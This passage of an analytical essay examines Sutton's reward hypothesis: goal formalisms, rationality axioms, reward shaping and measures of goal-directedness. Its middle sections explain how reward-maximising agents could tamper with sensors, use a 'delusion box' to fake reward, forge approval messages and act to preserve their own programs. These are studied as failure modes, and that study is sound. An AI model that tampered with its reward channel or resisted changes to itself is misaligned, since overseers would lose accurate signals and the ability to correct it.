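It can even help with some goals that violate independence. *Conditional value-at-risk* is the average result in a chosen fraction of the worst cases. If the fraction is one half, a coin flip between totals of 1 and 2 scores 1, the same as a guaranteed 1. Independence requires the coin flip to be better, because 2 is better than 1. *Optimizing Return Distributions* builds on earlier work by Bäuerle and Ott to find nearly optimal policies for this goal. The method solves an ordinary utility problem for a given starting stock, then searches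 for the best starting stock.

### Comparing ways to state a goal

Subramani, Williams and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating a goal. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They settled this question for all 289 ordered pairs, using a constant discount factor wherever one applies. Six of the 17 form a sequence in which each can express everything the previous ones can, and more:

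| Way of stating a goal | What determines a policy's rank | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted total | Maximise a weighted sum of speed and comfort |
| Reward machine | Expected discounted total, with a finite memory | Collect a parcel, then deliver it |
| Utility of histories | Average of a number assigned to each history | Arrive eventually, however late |
| Score for gambles | A number assigned to each gamble over histories | Maximise mean minus 4 × variance |
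| Ranking of gambles | Any complete and transitive ranking of gambles over histories | Put safety before revenue |
| Ranking of policies | Any complete and transitive ranking of policies | Be someone who would refuse a bribe that nobody will offer |

The goal of arriving eventually shows how this kind of proof works. Suppose a robot gets through a door as soon as it tries the handle. Its chance of getting through eventually is 0 if it never tries, but jumps to 1 if it tries with any positive probability at each step. With a reward machine and a discount factor below 1, a tiny change in the policy changes the expected total reward only slightly, so no such machine can reproduce this jump.

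Some goals require only a minimum chance of success. Suppose a manager wants at least a 50% chance that a project follows a particular plan, but doesn't care how far above 50% the chance is. A utility function on histories would have to assign the plan a higher number than the alternatives, so expected utility would keep rising until the chance reached 100%. A score assigned to gambles can stop rising at 50%.

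Other ways of stating goals can't all be ranked from least to most expressive. An agent's behaviour in its first hour doesn't affect its long-run average reward if its later behaviour is the same. A formula in temporal logic is either true or false of a history, so it can't rank three guaranteed outcomes without a tie. Markov rewards can account for early behaviour and rank three such outcomes, but they can't express some goals that long-run averages and temporal logic formulas can.

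Some of the comparisons depend on impractical constructions. For instance, Subramani and colleagues prove that a function of a single discounted total can express any utility function on histories. Their proof uses rewards that give every history a different total. If γ is 0.1 and each reward is a whole number from 0 to 8, a total of 3.141 can only come from the rewards 3, 1, 4 and 1. A computer with limited precision would soon lose the later digits. When policies have no memory, a function of several expected totals can be as expressive as a score for gambles, but it may need a separate reward for every possible step. With 50 locations and 4 actions, that could mean 50 × 4 × 50, or 10,000 rewards.

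The main comparison covers only policies without memory, although the order of the six kinds of goal in the table also holds for policies with memory. The researchers didn't measure how hard each kind is to optimise, but they suspect that none of the most expressive kinds is manageable in general.

### Are these goals rational?

Subramani and colleagues ask whether we would gain much from anything more expressive than a utility function on histories if a reasonable goal should satisfy continuity and independence.

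If we accept people's goals as they state them, Skalse and Abate's results make the reward hypothesis false. Firms set limits on averages and investors penalise variance, yet no Markov reward ranks policies as these goals do. Bowling and colleagues argue that goals with limits on averages do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes. This defence is circular unless there is an independent reason to accept the axioms, because otherwise it excludes goals only for lacking a matching reward.

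The best reason to accept independence is that violating it can make an agent abandon its own plans. Before the coin flip, the delivery firm plans to choose B on heads, because that gives an expected profit of 1.5. But once the coin lands on heads, B would exceed the carbon limit, so a firm that reconsiders chooses A. Its expected profit before the flip is therefore only 0.5. The investor has the same problem. Once the coin flip has paid out, picking 1 adds to the total without adding any uncertainty, so an investor who reconsiders always picks 1. That policy scores 0.5 instead of 1 by the investor's original standard.

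*Optimizing Return Distributions* identifies a related condition for planning one step at a time. If one plan is at least as good as another from every situation that might come next, it must also be at least as good before the agent knows which situation will come. For any goal that violates this condition, there is an environment where choosing the best next step can lead to a worse policy, even if the agent starts with a correct account of the best possible results. Designers therefore have a reason to prefer goals that satisfy the condition, but this isn't evidence that people's goals satisfy it.

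An agent can also avoid these losses by keeping to its original plan. A firm that applies its carbon limit to the whole gamble has no reason to apply it again after the coin lands. The drawback is that its choices then depend on events that didn't happen. After heads, it chooses B only because the coin might have landed on tails, while a firm with the same options but no coin toss chooses A.

This looks odd for a single coin flip, but less so for a firm with a thousand vans and a separate coin for each. About half the coins will land on tails, so the carbon savings that justify B do happen, in other vans. The firm's total carbon balance is then a property of a single history, and a designer can usually express a limit on it with a utility function and some memory. Many practical limits on averages may actually be limits on large totals. If so, they don't violate independence.

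Continuity has less support. The ferry operator's strict priority never forces it to abandon a plan, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows that goals with strict priorities can still have simple best policies. The main objection is that strict priority has extreme consequences, since the operator has to cancel every trip if a ship is even slightly safer in port. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* accepts that strict priorities suit only objectives that nobody is willing to trade off, and that these may be less common in practice. Most people who say that safety comes first still travel by ferry, so their actual goal probably satisfies continuity. But an operator that really would keep every ship in port is extreme but not confused, and its goal is a better counterexample to the reward hypothesis than a limit on an average or a penalty for variance.

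## Goals about the world and rewards the agent receives

In Sutton's sentence, reward is a signal that the agent *receives*, but most goals are about the state of the world. If a ferry sinks on a night when the radio is down, the operator has failed to keep it safe, even though nobody in the office has heard. Similarly, whether the parcel is in room 12 doesn't depend on what the robot observes.

The difference is harmless as long as the signal matches the fact. Suppose a sensor on the door of room 12 sends the robot a reward of 1 when it registers a delivery, and makes no mistakes unless the robot interferes with it. An attempt to deliver the parcel succeeds 80% of the time, while interfering with the sensor always makes it register a delivery.

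| Plan | Expected reward received | Chance that the parcel is in room 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Try to deliver | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Interfere at once | 1 | 0 |
| Try to deliver, and interfere if that fails | 1 | 0.8 |

An ideal maximiser of the reward signal it receives ranks an honest attempt last. It is indifferent between the other two plans, but if driving has any downside, it interferes immediately. A robot whose goal is delivery ranks immediate interference last.

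The two robots can still behave alike. If γ is 0.9 and interfering takes two steps longer than delivering, the reward for interfering is worth 0.81, slightly more than the 0.8 for delivering. If it takes three steps longer, the reward is worth 0.73, so the robot that maximises the signal delivers the parcel. It would interfere instead if someone left a screwdriver by the door and that made interfering fast enough.

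*Against rewards over observations* makes the same point with an agent rewarded for looking at blue objects. The agent may get more reward by showing itself plain blue images forever. Whether it can do this depends on the environment, so it can't be determined from the reward function alone.

A designer who knows about the screwdriver can repair the reward. The robot's history includes its own actions, so the designer can define the reward to be 1 only if the sensor registers a delivery and the robot has not touched the sensor. This works for every kind of interference the designer has thought of. It can't help with failures that leave no trace in the history, such as a delivery to the wrong room after somebody has swapped the signs on two identical rooms.

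### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem in its most general form. Their *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. One part of each action affects the outside world, and the other is a program that converts the world's true output into what the agent observes. The program initially leaves that output unchanged.

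They consider idealised agents based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs up every computable environment consistent with its experience. One of these agents maximises reward, which arrives as part of each observation and lies between 0 and 1. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most:

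P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not before. For the honest parcel robot, whose r̄ is 0.8, this threshold is 83%. The calculation favours honest behaviour, because it assumes that an agent without a box would get the maximum reward by behaving normally and nothing by trying to use one.

Another agent seeks a goal that it can achieve only once, and its utility halves with each step of delay. It doesn't maximise a reward signal, but it is still vulnerable to the box because Ring and Orseau define its goal in terms of observations. It can program the box to show it the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If real success takes ten steps and this sequence takes three, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1%.

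A third agent tries to predict its observations, so it uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box. It learns most from observations it did not expect, and the box can show only what the agent itself has programmed. This agent's utility also depends only on its history, so scoring histories does not always lead to self-delusion. However, seeking knowledge gives the agent no particular reason to deliver a parcel to room 12.

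Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximiser to a human drug user, except that it keeps its ability to reason and perceive the world. It needs to falsify only the reward in each observation and can leave the rest unchanged. Those accurate observations become useful when the environment can alter the agent's program. With a reward of 1 guaranteed, the agent only has to make sure nothing stops the reward. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its own program, so the designer's original task no longer affects what it does.

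According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. These arguments concern perfect maximisers that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau present several of theirs as informal arguments instead of proofs. They establish what follows if an agent wants the received signal above all else, but not whether training on reward produces such an agent.

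### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a human counterpart to the delusion box in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His imagined experience machine gives people any experience they like. A customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether we should plug in for life, and expected us to refuse. In his view, we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and it is not enough to feel as if we do and are.

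If the refusal is sincere, some human goals are about the world, because a person who cared only about the quality of her experience would have no reason to turn down a better one. But people may refuse for other reasons, such as a suspicion that the machine will break down or an attachment to the life they have. A woman who learned that she was already in the machine, and could leave it for an unfamiliar life outside, might well decide to stay. Her decision would suggest that people refuse partly because they dislike upheaval. The reward hypothesis covers all goals, however, so defending the claim that every goal concerns received experience would require explaining every refusal in such ways.

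The refusal is still compatible with a reward that depends on history. Plugging in is an action, so such a reward can penalise it, even if the machine then erases the customer's memory of it. But if somebody carries her into the machine while she sleeps, her history may match a real novelist's in every detail. She would still have preferred the real career, but a reward that depends only on her history would be the same in both cases.

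### Reward as a function of the world

Defenders of reward can reply by defining the reward as 1 when the parcel is in room 12, whether or not the robot or anyone else observes it. Readers of the forum LessWrong argued over this reply in the comments on *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments*, a post that questions whether utility functions are a good way to describe agents' goals.

One commenter thought the debate would be clearer in terms of reward instead of utility, because reward functions apply to sequences of decisions from the start. A critic objected that reward is normally something the agent can observe, so it can't express some preferences that seem coherent. The critic's example was utilitarianism, the view that everyone's happiness matters, including that of people the agent will never meet. The first commenter replied that if rewards can be unobservable, the reward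 at each step can be the net happiness in the world at that step, and a utilitarian is then trying to maximise reward.

The critic largely accepted this answer but kept an objection from physics. In relativity, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so there is no single correct way to divide the universe into time steps. This hardly matters for a plain total of happiness, since every division covers the same lives. It matters more if later happiness counts for less, because the order of two distant events can depend on the division. The critic preferred to add up happiness person by person across space and time.

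The defender's formula also works better for total happiness than for average happiness. If two people have lives worth 8 each, adding a third person whose life is worth 5 raises the total from 16 to 21 but lowers the average from 8 to 7. Rewarding changes in the average requires a state that includes a count of everyone who has lived so far. Adding this count is another case of state augmentation, so the need for it is not an objection to reward as such.

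Another commenter gave the more ordinary example of caring about the welfare of strangers in Mumbai without ever finding out how they are. Many human goals are like this. A grandparent who sets up a trust fund for a grandchild wants the grandchild to do well after the grandparent dies.

The reply explains how numbers can rank outcomes, but the agent no longer receives those numbers as reward. *Utility versus Reward function* defines a reward as something an agent receives, which depends on its actions and observations. A utility function assigns values to states of the world, and an agent can make good states more likely without receiving any utility. By these definitions, the utilitarian's unobservable reward is a utility divided into time steps.

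There is a way to get back to a number that depends on the agent's history. Suppose the robot has a probability model of the building. Its designer can set the reward for a completed history h as:

R(h) = probability that the parcel is in room 12, given h

The average of R over all the histories a plan might produce equals the plan's chance of success, so maximising expected R is the same as maximising the chance that the parcel is in room 12. If the robot has interfered with the sensor and kept the parcel, R is 0, whatever the sensor registers. If the delivery appears successful but there is a 5% chance that someone has swapped the signs, R is 0.95. An honest attempt then has an expected R of 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76, which is still higher than the 0 for interference.

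The robot cannot read this reward, R, from a sensor. It has to calculate R from a model that somebody has built or that the robot has learned, and R ranks plans correctly only if that model is right. R also has to change whenever the building changes, even though the goal stays the same.

### Learning without the signal

In ordinary trial-and-error learning, the agent has to receive a reward, because temporal-difference learning can't update a stored value without a number for r. Suppose two identical chutes lead from the mail room, one to room 12 and the other to the basement. The robot sees only that a parcel disappears. After it has sent a thousand parcels down each chute, its records of the two are the same, so it has no basis for choosing between them.

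*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* treats rewards of this kind as unlearnable in general. It proposes assigning rewards to states defined by their observable consequences. Two situations count as different states only if some course of action could reveal the difference. For example, having the parcel in the basement is a different state from having it in room 12 if the robot can take the lift to the basement and look. If nobody could ever detect a difference, the reward must be the same. The restriction is sensible for a designer who wants to train an agent, but a utilitarian would not accept it for people who are permanently out of reach, because utilitarians value those people's happiness whether or not anyone can detect it.

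Occasional observation is often enough. Suppose a clerk checks a random tenth of all deliveries and sends a reward of 1 for each parcel in the right place. After 1,000 trips with an 80% success rate, the robot has about 100 rewards, and their average will usually be within 4 percentage points of the true rate. The robot can learn from the checked trips and ignore the rest. This works only if the checks are unpredictable. If the clerk inspects only on Fridays, the rewards carry no information about what the robot does on other days.

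### Goals defined on a model

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving the agent a utility function that applies to its model of the world. The agent first infers the model from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from what the model represents. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he calls this the natural way to avoid *wireheading*, in which an agent takes direct control of its own reward. For example, a robot that scores imagined futures by whether the parcel is in room 12 has no reason to flip a switch that sends it reward.

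A model also lets the agent care about things it can't see. *AGI will have learnt utility functions* points out that an agent whose utility depends on its observations lacks object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when nobody is looking at them. Suppose a robot has to keep one parcel in each of three rooms and can see only one room at a time. If its utility is the number of parcels in view, it can never score more than 1 and gains nothing by filling a second room. If its utility is the number of parcels that are in the right rooms according to its model, it can score 3.

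Whether an agent deludes itself can depend on which model it uses to judge the future. Suppose the robot could tamper with its own memory so that it would later falsely believe it had delivered the parcel. If it scores a plan by where its present model predicts the parcel will be, tampering scores 0. If it scores a plan by what it will believe afterwards, tampering scores 1. A robot that uses the second method deludes itself even though its utility function is defined on its model, because its goal concerns its own future beliefs.

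Hibbard's approach also requires an accurate model. He replies that agents with inaccurate models face simpler dangers than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks other designs can do without accuracy, but his design has a difficulty of its own, because somebody has to specify which part of a learned model represents the parcel. In a handwritten model, the parcel is a named variable. In a large neural network, it may not correspond to any single part, and a utility function attached to the wrong part could reward something that merely tends to accompany parcels.

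In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that an agent built to maximise reward will often work against the people who use it, because its reward is not what they want. His alternative is a *value learner*, which starts with many possible utility functions and treats its experience as evidence about which is correct. It maximises the average of these functions, weighted by their probabilities.

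Suppose the building has a room 12 in each wing, and the robot puts the chance that the manager means the east wing at 70%. Delivering there without asking has an expected utility of 0.7. If asking the manager lowers utility by 0.1 and always gets a correct answer, asking first has an expected utility of 0.9, so the robot asks. The answer is useful only as evidence of what the manager wants. By contrast, a robot that maximises received reward might choose a forged message of approval over a real one that takes longer to arrive.

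A value learner gains nothing by forging messages if it takes account of who wrote them. But the designer must specify what counts as evidence, and can make mistakes there too. If the robot's rules treat any message containing the word "east" as proof, it can deliver to the east wing, write such a message itself and raise its expected utility from 0.7 to 1 without asking anyone. Dewey's approach therefore requires the designer to specify how to learn the goal instead of the goal itself, which is easier only if the designer understands evidence better than the goal.

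### The agent's goals and the designer's

Bowling and colleagues settle part of the dispute about observability by distinguishing subjective goals from objective ones. For objective goals, where an outside observer supplies the reward, they apply their theorem to the designer's sequence of observations instead of the agent's history.

Suppose the office manager watches room 12 through a camera and sends the robot a reward of 1 when a parcel appears. Interfering with the door sensor now earns nothing, while trying to deliver the parcel earns 0.8 on average. As long as the robot can't affect the camera or the message, maximising the received reward leads to the plan the manager prefers. The robot doesn't need to know what is in room 12, and it can learn by trial and error.

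Bowling and colleagues consider having the designer send the reward and the discount factor separately, or send a reward that is already discounted. They choose the second so that the agent receives a single number, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The robot then only has to add up the numbers, but the same action at the same door can bring different rewards. With γ at 0.9, a delivery worth 10 arrives as 9 after one stretch of corridor and as 7.29 after three. To predict these rewards, a learner that stores one value for each location would also need to keep track of how much discounting has already taken place.

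The distinction leaves two gaps between the signal and the world. The first is between room 12 and the manager. A photograph of a parcel in front of the camera looks the same to the manager as a real parcel, so a ranking of what the manager sees must place them equally. But the manager wants a real parcel in the room. The second gap is between the manager and the robot. If the robot can alter the manager's message on its way, the reward it receives is no longer the one the manager sent, and Ring and Orseau's argument applies again.

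Better observation narrows the first gap. The manager can add a scale under the parcel shelf, or ask the person in room 12 to sign for the delivery. In principle, the designer's observations could include every fact that matters to the goal. The reward would then rank plans exactly as the goal does, provided the goal satisfies the axioms. But the manager still wants the parcels to arrive while she is on holiday, when there may be nobody who can see room 12 and send the reward.

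## What the equivalence of two descriptions proves

It is easy to find a reward that matches a behaviour, even though finding one that matches a goal can be hard or impossible. If a robot receives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does, and γ is 0.9, its return is 10 under every policy, so every policy is optimal. A robot that delivers parcels and a robot that drives into walls both maximise this reward.

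A reward can also single out any policy that assigns one action to each state, by giving 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. Over ten steps, following the policy earns a total of 10, and departing from it only on the first step earns 9.

The same method works for a rock. If lying still is the only thing a rock can do, it has just one policy, which is optimal for every reward function. If rolling also counts as an option, a reward of 1 for lying still on flat ground and for rolling when pushed makes the rock's behaviour optimal. We learn nothing about rocks from this, because we already had to know how they behave to write the reward.

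These constructions don't contradict the proofs that some tasks have no matching Markov reward, because those proofs concern sets and rankings of policies. The robot guard's owner, for example, accepts two policies. Each has its own trivial reward, but that reward ranks the other policy last. A constant reward makes both policies optimal, but it also makes the two policies that the owner rejects optimal.

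### Coherence without goals

According to *coherence arguments*, an agent that violates expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. A very intelligent agent would presumably have corrected any such flaw that people could notice, so it would appear to them to maximise expected utility. Many people conclude that such an agent would pursue goals and would be dangerous if those goals were even slightly wrong.

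In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argues that an agent can maximise utility without pursuing goals. He assigns a utility of 1 whenever an agent takes the action its policy prescribes given the history so far, and 0 otherwise. Every agent with a definite policy then maximises utility. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither seems to have a goal, and there is no particular way to exploit either.

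Shah thinks these agents need not be stupid, because the twitching robot might contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on how it moves. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about builders and doesn't follow from the robot's intelligence. Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals may refuse to call the robot intelligent, but then the conclusion that intelligent agents have goals comes from the definition and not from coherence.

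The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is still useful to an agent that already has beliefs about probabilities and a consistent ranking of outcomes. But it rules out no behaviour when an observer sees only one sequence of choices in a predictable world and may count whole histories as outcomes, because the observer can always rank the history that happened above all the others. Bowling and colleagues avoid this problem because their theorem starts from preferences. For example, if the office manager ranks the deliveries before the robot sets out, the robot can fail to do what the manager prefers.

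This affects the argument that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and by mistake gives 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. That error wouldn't cause a catastrophe. Shah thinks the worry applies to errors about high-level concepts, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Coherence arguments don't show that an AI system will have a utility function defined in terms of such concepts.

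A good reply to the claim that all reward descriptions are equally empty is that a simple reward function can predict behaviour better than a list of actions. Suppose a building has 50 locations and a robot has four possible actions in each. Listing its action in every location takes two bits per location, or 100 bits, and a reward for following the list contains the same 100 bits. Naming one destination takes about 6 bits. The observer also needs a map and a method for finding routes, but can reuse them for every other destination. After watching the robot in ten locations, an observer who is compiling a list knows nothing about the other forty. An observer who has guessed the destination can predict what the robot will do in those forty, and what detour it will take if builders close a corridor.

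Shah accepts part of this. He expects that an agent will pursue goals most of the time if it maximises an explicitly represented utility function, because such a function has to be relatively simple.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison between goals and mechanical rules into a probability. An observer describes an *agent* by the function it optimises and a *device* by a rule that connects inputs to outputs. Starting from equal odds, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

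P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or many possible rules.

A falling stone is better described as a device than as an agent. Newton's laws predict its path, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why that path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind Go program, can naturally be described as an agent, even when it reacts to each position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the goal of winning at Go takes only a few words to state.

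Orseau and colleagues tested the method on paths through a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent's possible goals were the balloons, while a device could respond only to the cell ahead and its own last move. Running in circles for 25 steps was over 250 million times more probable for a device than for an agent. Going straight to the magenta balloon was about 940 times more probable for an agent. A path that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still nearly 100,000 times more probable for an agent, because a simple reactive rule is very unlikely to reach the balloon at all.

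The result depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. For example, a path that led towards one balloon and then turned back to another looked like an agent's if agents could change goals on the way, and otherwise like a device's. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their probability subjective. They also note that the list of all computable devices includes a general planner with a goal written into it. For an observer with unlimited computing power, describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most a fixed number of extra bits.

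MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random guessing instead of a mechanical rule. For a single decision, they predict that the probability of an action is proportional to:

exp(β × expected utility)

The number β measures how reliably the system pursues the utility, and takes whatever value predicts the real behaviour best. The score is the average logarithm of the predicted probabilities, minus the same average for random guesses. Suppose a mouse can turn left or right and turns towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so with natural logarithms the score is:

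(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because β can be negative.

A constant reward scores 0 for every policy, because it predicts no better than guessing. A reward for following one's own policy is harder to exclude. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy can get the maximum score if the utility function can depend on the agent's actions. They avoid this by using functions of other variables, such as where the mouse ends up, and mention penalising complicated functions as an alternative.

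This solution doesn't fully deal with the rock, because the rock's score depends on whether the person building the model counts rolling as an option. If the rock has only one option, it scores 0. If it can stay or roll and always stays, it scores 0.69 for the goal of being where it is, the same as the perfect mouse.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a stone described as craving cheese, though they grant that the formal definition may already exclude it. Their stronger objection is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour fits all three.

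An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows the same difficulty. They enlarged the goal region in a small grid from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. The score for the true reward fell as the task got easier, because more policies would have done well by chance. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour was stronger evidence for a narrower goal than for its actual one.

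These objections show that a score depends on the options and variables in the model, but they don't make all descriptions equally good. If the mouse is hungry but ignores a biscuit, hunger alone doesn't explain its behaviour. Some finer distinction will always remain untested, as with most scientific hypotheses.

A system may also pursue a goal badly because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a system's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means performance no better than random. A system that is bad at measuring blocks may build a tower of the wrong height and still score 1 if it does its best with the measurements it can make. This measure takes the task as given, so it can't identify an unknown goal.

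In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the system. They asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to navigate mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change its performance, as one would expect if it was heading for the goal. But when they put a useless key in a maze without a door, the model picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

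A reward for reaching the goal square predicts most of this behaviour but not the detours. An observer could explain the detours by adding a small reward for keys, or by supposing that the model mistakenly expected to need one, and the moves fit both explanations. Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that extract information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A map isn't a reward, but such evidence can help decide between descriptions that fit the same moves.

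### Many rewards for one goal

Many reward functions can describe the same goal. Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant success, a practice called *reward shaping*. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, notes that its results vary. Suppose the parcel robot gets an extra 10 for every stretch of dry corridor it covers towards room 12. Delivering by the dry route now returns 31.7, but driving back and forth on the first stretch forever returns 42.6.

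Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this sort to the form of the extra reward, and found a form that is safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole history, the extra rewards add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

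The terms with Φ(s₁), Φ(s₂) and so on cancel in pairs. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, so the policies keep their order.

For the parcel robot, let the potential along the dry route be 0 at the start, 3 after one stretch, 6 after two and 9 at the door. It returns to 0 after the delivery.

| Step | Original reward | Extra reward | New reward |
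|---|---|---|---|
| First dry stretch | −1 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Second dry stretch | −1 | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Third dry stretch | −1 | 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Wet stretch | −5 | 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Delivery | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 | 1 |

Dry route: 1.7 + 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.81 × 1.1 + 0.729 × 1 = 4.58

Wet route: 3.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 4

Every reward in the table has changed, but both returns are the same as before. Driving back and forth no longer increases the return, because going back to the start carries an extra penalty of 3, which, after discounting, cancels the 2.7.

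This only appears to conflict with the Markov reward theorem, under which a goal determines its rewards up to multiplication by a positive number. The theorem concerns rankings of all finite histories, including unfinished ones, for which shaping leaves a term γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the total. A robot that drives the dry route and stops at the door has a total of −2.71 under the original rewards, which is worse than never setting out, and 3.85 under the new rewards, which is better. Shaping therefore changes the ranking of unfinished trips but preserves the ranking of policies over unlimited time.

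A designer can make a sensible reward look like a trivial one. If the designer sets the potentials to the values under the best policy (4.58, 6.2, 8 and 10), every step of the dry route has a new reward of 0, and entering the wet corridor has a reward of −0.58. The reward for delivering parcels has become a reward for following the best policy, much like the reward for the rock.

Two rewards can agree on the best behaviour in one environment and still express different goals. The difference appears when the building changes. Suppose the fire door is locked one day in four, and waiting in front of it has a potential of 0. The dry route now has an expected return of −1.82 under the shaped reward, so the wet route is better, as it is under the original reward. With a reward of 1 for following the old directions, the dry route would still be optimal.

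As a partial converse, Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further knowledge of the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes every change to a reward that preserves these policies. It cites earlier findings that watching an agent in several tasks leaves fewer candidate rewards, as the locked door does here.

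A goal can also be hard to distinguish from an expectation. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, cites a 2003 result by Wiewiora that a designer can get the advantages of shaping by adding the potentials to the learner's initial estimates instead of changing the reward. If one robot receives extra reward for approaching a door, and another receives none but starts out expecting more reward from states near the door, someone watching them learn may be unable to tell which one is receiving the extra reward.

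### From reward to a target state

Conversely, a reward can be translated into a target state. In an endless task with bounded rewards and γ below 1, the rewards can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The task is then changed so that it ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. If it ends after a step with reward r, the agent moves to a state called "success" with probability r, and otherwise to one called "failure".

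The chance that the task ends on the first step is 1 − γ, on the second γ(1 − γ), and so on. For a given sequence of rewards, the chance of success is therefore:

(1 − γ)r₁ + γ(1 − γ)r₂ + γ²(1 − γ)r₃ + … = (1 − γ)G

Averaged over the possible sequences, the chance of success is (1 − γ) times the expected return, so both measures rank policies in the same order. With γ at 0.9, the task has a 10% chance of ending after each step, and an agent with an expected return of 5 has a 50% chance of success.

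The parcel robot's rewards run from −5 to 10, so the rescaled reward is (r + 5)/15. The zeros after the delivery have to stay in the calculation, and each becomes 1/3. Adding 5 to every step then adds the same 50 to every return, which doesn't affect the order. For the dry route, the chance of success is:

| Part of the history | Chance that the task ends there | Rescaled reward | Contribution to success |
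|---|---|---|---|
| First dry stretch | 10% | 4/15 | 2.67% |
| Second dry stretch | 9% | 4/15 | 2.40% |
| Third dry stretch | 8.1% | 4/15 | 2.16% |
| Delivery | 7.29% | 1 | 7.29% |
| All later steps | 65.61% | 1/3 | 21.87% |

The total is 36.4%, compared with 36.0% for the wet route. By formula, these are (4.58 + 50)/150 and (4 + 50)/150.

"Success" here is a strange target. The manager wanted a parcel in room 12, and without the random ending both routes would deliver it there every time. The robot now aims to win a lottery whose odds depend on the designer's 10, 5 and 1. Somebody still has to choose those numbers, which now appear in the probabilities instead of the reward.

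*Solving POMDPs* (Bonet and Geffner, 2009) uses a random ending to convert discounted problems into *goal problems*, in which an agent has to reach a target state at the lowest expected cost. It subtracts each reward from a constant larger than any reward, so that all costs are positive, and moves the agent to the target with probability 1 − γ at each step. If the constant is 11, a dry stretch costs 12, the wet stretch 16, the delivery 1 and each later step 11. The expected cost is 110 minus the original return, or 105.42 for the dry route and 106 for the wet one. Every policy eventually reaches the target and none can reach it sooner than another, so the policies are ranked only by the costs of their steps.

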